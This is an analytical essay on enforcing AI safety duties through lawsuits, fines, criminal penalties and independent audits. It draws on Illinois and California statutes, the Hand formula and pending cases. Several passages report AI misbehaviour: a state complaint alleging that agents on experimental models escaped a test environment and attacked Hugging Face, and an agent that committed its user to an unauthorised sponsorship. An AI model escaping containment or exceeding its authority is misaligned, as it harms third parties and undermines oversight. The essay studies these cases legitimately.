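# Civil liability and independent verification as means of enforcing AI safety obligations

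## Tort law, verification bodies and the ways a safety obligation is enforced

Civil liability and independent verification are two ways to hold companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to their safety obligations. Civil liability is a duty to pay for harm, which a court imposes when an injured person sues and wins. Independent verification is a check on a company or its product by an outside body, sometimes one that a government has approved. Courts have long made manufacturers pay for injuries, and outside inspectors have long examined boilers and company accounts, but the American statutes that apply these methods to advanced AI mostly date from 2025 and 2026.

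Those statutes mainly regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, is typical. Most of its duties fall on developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

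A safety obligation might require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks, before releasing it. Illinois imposes this requirement indirectly. From January 2028, a large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. If the developer commits to a pre-release test in its framework, skipping the test breaks the law. The weakness is that the developer decides what to promise. California's earlier law, SB 53, has a similar design, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that a company could comply while promising to do almost nothing.

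Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test on its model, then skips the test to meet a launch date. A software firm builds an office assistant on the model. One of the firm's customers uses the assistant to break into the network of a hospital, which then cancels operations for a week. The company that trained the model is the developer, the software firm is the deployer, and the customer is the user. The hospital and its patients are bystanders, who never agreed to anything. A verifier may have examined the model or the developer. The state writes the rules, approves verifiers, runs the courts and employs the attorneys general and prosecutors who bring cases. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both trains models and offers them to the public through ChatGPT.

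### The vocabulary of civil claims

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* summarises California's version, which makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The standard of care is the level of precaution a court treats as reasonable in the circumstances. In the hospital's case, the parties would argue over whether a reasonable developer would have run the test.

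Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. The skipped test would matter much less, because the developer would owe the same amount even after months of thorough testing. Strict liability therefore gives a developer a reason to test only to the extent that testing prevents harm it would otherwise pay for. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if harm occurs, so the precaution itself protects it from liability.

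A winning plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss as far as money can. For the hospital, these would cover repairs and lost income. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter, but they reserve them for conduct much worse than carelessness, such as fraud or a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

The standard of proof is how sure a judge or jury must be before finding against a defendant. In most civil cases, the plaintiff's account only has to be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many states, including California, require "clear and convincing evidence" for punitive damages, which is a standard between those two.

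### One broken obligation, four consequences

| Means | Who starts it | What sets it off | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by a victim | The injured person | Harm | Damages, paid to the victim |
| Civil penalty | Usually an attorney general | A breach of the rule, with or without harm | A fine, paid to the state |
| Criminal prosecution | A prosecutor | Conduct that a statute makes a crime | A fine, or prison for individuals |
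| Failed check | The verifier | Evidence that falls short of the standard | A written finding |

The hospital can sue for ordinary negligence but not for breach of the testing promise itself, because the Illinois Act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the bill's first chamber passed, states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The hospital would therefore offer the skipped test as evidence of carelessness, but would still have to connect it to the break-in. If nobody had misused the model, the hospital would have no claim, even though the developer would have broken the same promise.

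In Illinois, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can seek a civil penalty (a fine in a non-criminal case) when a developer fails to follow its own framework, even if no one has been harmed. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a first violation is always less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The money goes to a state fund, so a hospital harmed by the violation would receive none of it.

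Detecting a violation is the harder problem. An outsider cannot see that a developer has skipped a test, and the attorney general may learn of it only after something has gone badly wrong. ARI argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state risks enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

California's largest case so far fits that worry. The state's Attorney General announced a suit against OpenAI on 15 November 2026 in the statement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored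 warning signs in the preceding weeks, and learned what had happened only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The state still has to prove these claims. The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Besides fines, it seeks an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and abatement, which is the removal of a public nuisance.

A prosecutor would have trouble bringing a charge over the skipped test, because the Illinois Act attaches only a civil penalty to breaking a framework, and a criminal charge would need some other law. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, is looking for one. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT aided or abetted a gunman who attacked Florida State University the year before. Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats of harm and on reporting crimes, Fortune (2026)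 reported, while OpenAI denied any responsibility for the shooting. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) adds a demand for organisation charts on three dates and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT, the sort of record a prosecutor would need to trace a decision to a named person. In late September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described a probe into possible charges. Uthmeier has also proposed a statute that would impose criminal penalties on companies when their chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. A developer that skipped a test would presumably fall outside that proposal if no crime followed, because the proposal concerns what a chatbot does.

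The last possibility is that a verifier asks for the test records and finds none. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must report any material deviation from the Act's requirements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General. The auditor cannot fine the developer, compensate the hospital or withdraw the model. Because the audit is annual, the auditor may not report the missing records until months after the release.

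### Before harm and after it

A victim's lawsuit comes after harm, because without an injury there is nothing to compensate. Outside checks and fines for missing tests can come before any accident, if the law allows it. The prospect of a lawsuit also influences developers before any harm occurs, if they expect to lose and to have to pay.

A court that hears the hospital's case knows which danger materialised and can ask what would have prevented it. A verifier working before release has to guess which dangers matter and then measure them with unreliable evaluations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and notes how hard it is to foresee the ways people will use or misuse a system. The argument for accepting this uncertainty is that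 damages repair some losses badly and others not at all. They can replace a week of the hospital's income but cannot compensate a patient who died that week.

A plaintiff can also ask a court to restrict a developer's future conduct. Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, separate from its criminal investigation, and in September asked the judge to temporarily halt the development of new models until OpenAI puts additional safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). If the judge granted the request, a lawsuit over past conduct would set safety conditions on future development, as a regulator might.

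A model can also cause harm before it is released. According to California, the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models. A duty to test before release would not have prevented the attack, and the testing itself might have led to it. The obligation that mattered was to contain and watch a model during the tests.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that verification can apply to a model before release, a product built on it, a particular deployment, or a system already in use. In the hospital's case, a clean result for the model alone might reveal little about the office assistant that the software firm built on it. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that verification should continue after deployment, because systems change and earlier findings become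 outdated.

### Verifiers, and what gives their findings force

An auditor is an outside assessor who checks a company's conduct or system against set requirements. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess whether an AI system meets stated safety criteria. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, defines an IVO as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so an auditor without that designation will not be an IVO in California.

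Two more words are easy to confuse. Certification is a verifier's formal statement that a defined system meets a defined standard. Accreditation is approval of the verifier itself by a higher body. When a state authorises a garage to inspect cars, it accredits the garage; when the garage passes a particular car, it certifies the car. (Usage varies, and Kalkar and colleagues also write of certifying individual evaluators, as a professional body might certify an accountant.)

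In every version, a verifier produces a finding. Kalkar and colleagues treat it as a principle of good design that findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", and that regulators, courts, insurers and buyers should decide what follows from them. But if none of those parties acts, a developer can fail a check and carry on as before. So any law that relies on verification has to set a consequence for a bad finding or a reward for a good one.

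One answer is to hand the finding to a public enforcer, as Illinois does by sending the audit report to its Attorney General. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a federal discussion draft of June 2026 that would go further. Under the draft, called the Great American AI Act, a federal centre would license IVOs, receive their results and refer matters to the Attorney General for enforcement. The same analysis quotes a stronger proposal from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Under that rule, a failed check would stop the office assistant before it reached the hospital's attacker, without a lawsuit. Which models the rule would stop depends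 on its threshold. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic's own draft bill proposes government action only where an evaluation finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a skipped hacking test might never meet that description.

Private parties can also help enforce a verification body's findings. An insurer might charge more to cover a developer with a bad report, and a hospital group might refuse to buy from that developer.

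The remaining answer uses tort law, and it links liability and verification most closely. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies in exchange for protection from tort suits over their users' misuse. A certified developer might then owe the hospital nothing. An early version of SB 813 offered weaker protection. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so a court would assume this until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. It also required certifying bodies to decertify models that fell short, which would have removed the presumption for later injuries.

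Rewards of this kind depend on the threat of a lawsuit, because a developer that does not expect to be sued, or does not expect to lose, has little reason to pay for a certificate whose main benefit is a legal defence. Lawsuits can also depend on verification, because the hospital cannot inspect the developer's internal work and may never learn that the test was missing unless someone with access has checked.

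The legislature dropped the presumption before it passed SB 813. The enacted law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. In a suit over harm from an AI system, it makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", but it does not specify how a court should treat an audit that the developer failed. A developer considering a voluntary audit therefore has to weigh a modest benefit in court against the risk of creating a document that a future plaintiff could use against it.

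## Why enforce through civil liability rather than criminal penalties

A legislature could make it a crime for a developer to break its own safety framework. The states with frontier safety laws have all chosen fines instead. California and New York passed theirs first, and Illinois was third (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The usual argument for civil enforcement is that under criminal law, prosecutors have to prove too much, vague duties are hard to enforce, frightened employees have a reason to hide evidence, and victims have to wait for someone else to act.

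### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, which can be hard to find in any one person at a large company. In the hospital's case, one engineer may have known that nobody ran the hacking test, another may have suspected that the model was good at hacking, and the executive who approved the launch may have known neither. Because the risk was uncertain, even an executive who knew about the missing test could have sincerely believed that the model was harmless. The hospital's lawyers can avoid most of these problems by suing for negligence, because they can win without showing what anyone at the company was thinking.

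Florida's attorney general is pursuing OpenAI through both a civil suit and a criminal investigation, which allows a rough comparison. According to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026), he filed the civil suit after two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. By September, the civil case had led to a request for a court order, but the criminal investigation had not yet produced a charge. Aiding a crime generally requires intent to help commit it. OpenAI says its models repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support, which would make that intent harder to prove.

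Legislators can relax the requirement, though. American federal courts already hold a company responsible for an employee's crime if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Federal food and drug law goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent. He was fined $250. A state could write a similar offence for AI executives, but because it could convict blameless people, it would be easiest to defend with a light punishment, which would add little to a civil fine.

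Civil cases also require a lower standard of proof than criminal ones. A jury that thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer knowingly skipped the test should find for the plaintiff in a civil case but acquit in a criminal one. This difference matters most when the parties dispute causation, such as whether the test would have revealed the weakness that the attacker used, and less when the developer's own logs show that no test took place.

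It is also arguably unfair to use civil procedure just because civil cases are easier to win. The criminal standard of proof protects defendants from severe punishment on doubtful evidence, and a fine of several hundred million dollars is severe. If legislators raised civil penalties to that level, developers could reasonably ask for a standard closer to the "clear and convincing" evidence that many states require for punitive damages.

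### Vague duties and frightened employees

People should be able to tell in advance what the criminal law forbids, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague. Safety duties for AI are often vague on purpose, because nobody yet knows which precautions work. Illinois, for example, requires a developer to have a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities and applies mitigations. A duty of reasonable care is even vaguer, but courts accept it in negligence cases, where a defendant who misjudges what the duty requires has to pay damages but doesn't go to prison.

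Some duties in the same statute are precise. The Illinois General Assembly gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A criminal clause could be limited to duties like these. But many of the precise duties concern paperwork, and most people would consider prison excessive for a late report unless the delay was deliberate and dangerous.

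Criminal penalties could also weaken what developers promise. Each developer writes its own framework, so an executive who faced prison for breaking it would have a strong reason to promise less. Fines create the same incentive to a lesser degree.

The effect on evidence is harder to judge. An engineer who fears prosecution may stop writing down doubts, or hire a lawyer and decline to answer questions, since individuals in the United States have a right not to incriminate themselves. Investigators of an AI accident would need those written doubts. But civil suits also make companies careful about what they put in writing, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. And a prosecutor, unlike a civil plaintiff, can offer leniency to the first employee who cooperates.

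Illinois and California have tried to bring out evidence by protecting employees who report problems. Illinois forbids retaliation against staff whose work covers critical safety risks when they disclose a violation or a catastrophic danger. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. These protections could also accompany criminal penalties, but they would then do less for an employee who had helped cause the problem and feared being charged.

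### Who brings the case and who receives the money

The clearest advantage of a civil suit is that it can compensate victims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes liability as a way to make victims whole and encourage companies to comply with the law. Victims can also start a case themselves, without a prosecutor's permission. Condon reports that a Canadian woman sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide.

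This argument supports tort law but does little to support civil penalties. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under the California and Illinois statutes, so an attorney general who lacks the staff or the will to sue can leave the law unenforced, just as a prosecutor can. The New York and Illinois statutes expressly bar private suits for violations. California's has no express bar, as Wilson Sonsini points out, so a victim there has slightly more room to argue for a right to sue. Criminal law can also help victims, since a court can order an offender to pay restitution, but only after a conviction.

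### How large a fine has to be

If the penalty is to be a fine, it has to be large enough to matter. The standard economic treatment comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, who asked how much a state should spend on catching offenders, how heavily it should punish them, and in what form. The basic formula is:

expected sanction = probability of being caught × size of the sanction

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when its gain is larger than the expected sanction, which is the sanction multiplied by the probability of being caught. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine therefore deters about as well as a certain fine of $100. To deter the company, the sanction has to exceed the gain divided by that probability.

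Suppose skipping the hacking test lets the developer launch a few weeks early, which is worth $20 million. If the state has a 10% chance of finding out, the sanction has to exceed $200 million to deter the developer.

The statutory maximums are far below that. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Illinois copied New York's limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 had higher limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

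| Law | Maximum, first violation | Maximum, each later violation | Expected fine at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | $100,000, then $300,000 |
| New York, final limits | $1 million | $3 million | $100,000, then $300,000 |
| New York, as first passed in 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

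In the example, the expected fine for a first violation is 0.5% of the gain. Even if the state were certain to catch the violation, the developer would still come out $19 million ahead. An attorney general could try to count one course of conduct as many violations, but reaching $200 million would take 200 violations in California and 68 in Illinois, and neither penalty clause specifies how to count them. Illinois does set a daily fine for a different breach, operating without a current disclosure statement, but the fine is $1,000, so a developer that ignored that duty for a whole year would owe $365,000.

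These figures somewhat overstate the temptation to break a framework, because a developer that does so also risks bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits. The formula also assumes that a small chance of a huge fine deters as well as a large chance of a moderate one. This is not true of a risk-seeking company, which will be deterred more by a higher chance of detection than by a higher fine. Even so, the maximum fines are so low that on their own they can deter only breaches that gain the developer very little.

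### When prison adds something

A weak fine does not by itself justify prison. A fine moves money from one party to another, while prison uses public money and takes years of the prisoner's life. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, therefore argues that society should use a larger fine whenever it could replace some prison time and deter just as many people.

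Prison becomes useful when the fine needed for deterrence is more than the offender owns. A low chance of detection or a large gain from the offense raises the necessary fine, and a defendant with few assets reaches that limit sooner. The size of the possible harm also matters, because the burdens of prison are justified only if it prevents something serious.

On this reasoning, the developer in the example should face a much higher fine and no prison. Most companies large enough for the Illinois Act to cover could probably pay $200 million. But the answer changes for the largest harms. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If the state had a 10% chance of tracing such an incident to the developer's breach, a fine that made the developer bear the full expected cost would have to exceed $10 billion, which is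 twenty times the revenue at which the Act begins to apply.

Individuals reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner than companies do. Few managers could pay even a $1 million fine, and a manager who skips a test may win a promotion while the company pays the fine. A company facing a serious fine has reason to supervise its managers and dismiss the reckless ones, which works for middle managers but less well when the person taking the risk runs the company.

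Shavell (1987) later argued in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that a state should design punishments such as prison so that it rarely has to impose them. If courts had perfect information, they would never impose them, because everyone who could be deterred would obey, but real courts have imperfect information and do impose them. The case for prison is therefore strongest where a court is unlikely to mistake lawful conduct for a crime, which counts against using prison to enforce a duty as open-ended as reasonable care.

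### Criminal proposals from 2024 to 2026

California came close to adopting a narrow criminal penalty in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol for models that cost over $100 million to train. Early versions required developers to make their submissions under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie in them could have been a crime.

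The bill's opponents described something much broader. Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener answered that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that incorrect predictions about a model aren't either. He was right about the law, because a perjury conviction in California requires proof that the defendant wilfully stated that something was true while knowing it was false. Critics also had a more plausible worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause.

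In August 2024 Wiener removed the bill's perjury provision. The sponsors' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, stressed that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability". The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, so a developer that skipped a test would have paid nothing if neither resulted. Brookings considers this limit, which Anthropic had requested, a significant loss of protection. It doubts that the perjury change mattered much, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are even rarer because intent is hard to prove.

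Dropping the clause did not satisfy the bill's opponents. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* granted that fines were better than jail, but said they would still bankrupt any individual or small company. Given the $100 million threshold, few small companies would have had to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The dropped clause would rarely have sent anyone to prison, but it had given opponents one of their most effective arguments. That may partly explain why later state laws rely on fines.

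The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model federal bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, proposed permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, emergency powers and changes to civil liability. The group's communications director said the bill would "impose civil and criminal liability on developers", as quoted in FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers* (2024). The draft had no sponsor in Congress when the group released it in April, according to a forum post titled *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

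The most severe proposal, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who violate or try to circumvent the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty it compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

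Shavell's conditions fit this bill better than they fit a skipped test. If a superintelligent system could disempower humanity, no fine would match the harm, and a company that expected to own such a system might not care about fines. The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Lawyers could argue over whether some models already on sale meet that definition. A researcher might also not know before training a model whether it would meet the definition, and a forecast is a weak basis for a 20-year sentence.

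### Lying to a verifier

Someone who prefers civil enforcement for almost everything could still support making it a crime to lie to a verifier. The usual objections to criminal penalties are much weaker here. The duty is clear, because an employee who tells an auditor that a test took place knows whether it did. Lying also involves a guilty state of mind by definition. And false answers weaken every other sanction by making violations less likely to be caught.

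Suppose that, in the earlier example, an honest audit raises the chance of detecting the skipped test from 10% to 50%, and the fine is $40 million. A developer that doesn't deceive the auditor now expects to pay $20 million, which cancels its gain from skipping the test. If an employee deceives the auditor and detection falls back to 10%, the expected fine drops to $4 million, so the lie saves the developer $16 million. To remove that benefit, the state would have to add a $160 million penalty for lying, so that a 10% chance of paying $200 million again equals $20 million. A company might be able to pay that, but the employee who lied could not, and this is the situation in which Shavell's argument supports prison.

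Illinois currently treats such a lie as a civil matter. Its Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it should cover what a developer tells its auditor. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the framework, so a developer that has skipped a test risks at most another $3 million by lying about it. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the penalty clause does not specifically mention withholding them. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit with missing documents did not meet the Act's requirements.

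The Act excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can bring a fine. That standard is sensible for civil liability but would be too harsh for a crime. A legislature could keep the civil rule and also make it a crime to knowingly give a verifier false facts or to destroy records to mislead one. The crime would not cover forecasts or opinions, which Wiener said were also excluded under SB 1047.

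One precedent is the federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something important, though it would not usually cover a lie to a private auditor working under a state statute. Federal securities rules also forbid a public company's directors and officers to mislead its accountants, and a wilful breach can lead to prosecution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that even the March 2025 draft of California's SB 813, which offered certified developers a broad defence against lawsuits, withheld that defence in cases of intentional misconduct.

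The main objection to criminal penalties for lying is that honest employees might stop talking to auditors for fear that a prosecutor would treat a mistake as a lie. Brookings suggests that deliberate lies about a safety protocol might deserve criminal liability because the potential harms are so large, even if prosecutors seldom pursued it. If a named executive had to sign a short list of factual statements, such as which tests the company ran and on what dates, junior staff would have less to fear and a prosecutor would know whose state of mind to investigate. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report but does not require an executive to sign the framework.

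### Matching the sanction to the breach

A daily fine is appropriate for late or missing paperwork, if it is high enough for a large company to notice. Civil penalties are also appropriate for careless breaches of a framework and disputes about whether a precaution was good enough, but the current maximums are too low for this purpose. A legislature could tie them to the developer's revenue or its gain from the breach without exceeding what most covered companies can pay. If the breach injures someone, a tort suit should follow, because only the victim's own claim reliably compensates the victim.

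Criminal penalties make most sense for deceiving a verifier, destroying evidence and defying a direct order. If a court or regulator has ordered a named company to shut down a particular model, the company knows what it must do, and continuing to run the model is good evidence of intent. American courts can already punish people for contempt when they disobey an injunction.

The hardest case is a developer that runs the hacking test, sees an alarming result and releases the model anyway, without lying about it. If the model injures someone, a jury might award punitive damages for conscious disregard of safety. If nobody is hurt, the state can seek only a small fine, and only if the release violated the framework. Making it a crime to knowingly release a dangerous model would fill that gap, but legislators would have to specify in advance which test results make a release unlawful. In California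 and Illinois, developers still set those thresholds themselves.

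## What a person harmed by an AI system must prove

The frontier AI statutes leave compensation to ordinary tort law. An injured person usually sues in negligence, product liability, or both. To win in negligence, the plaintiff must prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the harm is a kind for which courts award damages.

### Duty

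A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care for other people's safety, and a judge decides whether one exists. California imposes this duty broadly. The main exception is for harm that someone else inflicts. A person who merely learns that a stranger is planning an attack generally has no duty to prevent it unless a special relationship creates one. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court found such a relationship between psychotherapists and their patients, so a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

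OpenAI is relying on this exception in the lawsuits over a Canadian school shooting. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The families' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), filed the first seven suits in a California federal court on 29 April. The families allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). People who were present, including students, filed thirty more complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI argues in its December motion to dismiss that it has no "special duty to warn" like a psychotherapist's (quoted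 in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).

The exception protects people who fail to help, but not people who make the danger worse. The families can argue that it does not apply because they also allege that OpenAI supplied a dangerously defective product. If ChatGPT made the attack more likely, OpenAI contributed to the danger and the ordinary duty should apply. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures could help OpenAI as evidence that the safeguards mostly worked, or help the families as evidence that OpenAI had ample warning about this user.

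The hospital from the earlier example can more easily argue that the developer owed it a duty. It objects to the developer's own decision to release a model without running the hacking test, not to a failure to report someone.

### Breach and the Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a sunken barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the man responsible for it was ashore, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that the answer depended on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). A precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm times its size:

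B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of harm. L covers the losses of everyone at risk, because the developer had to decide whether to take the precaution before knowing who would be harmed.

Suppose again that running the hacking test delays a launch at a cost of $20 million, and that a serious attack would cost its victims $2 billion in total. If the test and the repairs that followed would have cut the chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%, they were worth 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, and skipping them was negligent. If they would have cut the chance by only half a percentage point, they were worth $10 million, and a reasonable developer could have skipped them. The break-even point is a reduction of one percentage point, and nobody can currently estimate the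 misuse risk of a new model that precisely. The formula is most useful for cheap precautions. Almost any estimate of the risk would have justified a $50,000 test.

Judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person or company would have done, rather than giving them the Hand formula. The parties then argue from evidence such as what other developers do and what the defendant promised in its own framework. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle whether the defendant was careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for not carrying working radios even though most tugs had none. Similarly, an AI developer can't escape liability just by showing that its competitors skipped the same test.

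A plaintiff can also establish breach through negligence per se, by showing that the defendant violated a safety law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. Plaintiffs use this approach in four of the eight ChatGPT cases described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A hospital in California might use SB 53 this way, arguing that a developer that broke its published framework was presumptively negligent. The developer would reply that the legislature assigned enforcement to the Attorney General, and that a company's own promise is not a safety standard set by law.

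### Causation and damage

The plaintiff must then show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. The hospital could fail on this point even if the developer was plainly careless. Suppose the experts agree that the test had an 80% chance of revealing the dangerous ability, and that the resulting safeguards had a 60% chance of stopping this attacker. The chance that the test would have prevented the break-in is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The hospital loses the whole claim because it has to show a chance above 50%, although it would recover all of its damages if the figure were 51%.

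The harm must also be a reasonably foreseeable result of the breach, a requirement that lawyers call proximate cause. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that this requirement is hard to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user who gives a vague instruction cannot predict how the agent will carry it out. One response is to describe the risk more generally. It is foreseeable that criminals will use a capable model for hacking, even if no one could foresee a particular break-in. Courts already describe risks this way for other products. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide the blame between a developer and a user when both contributed.

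Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao proposes that courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. Such a log would be better evidence than most accident victims have, but the company usually holds it, so the plaintiff must first obtain it.

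California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. If several parties are at fault, a California jury assigns each a percentage, but each defendant can be liable for all of the plaintiff's economic losses. For example, a developer found 10% responsible for an attack on a hospital could have to pay the hospital's whole repair bill if the attacker has no money.

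The need to prove damage often limits claims against software companies. Courts readily compensate physical injury and property damage, but they are much more reluctant to compensate purely economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury to the plaintiff's person or property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, the California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. A patient whose condition worsened because the hospital cancelled an operation has suffered a physical injury, which courts readily compensate. The hospital's own claim for a week's lost income is stronger if the attack damaged its equipment than if the attack only locked staff out of their files.

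### Defective design, missing warnings and the meaning of "product"

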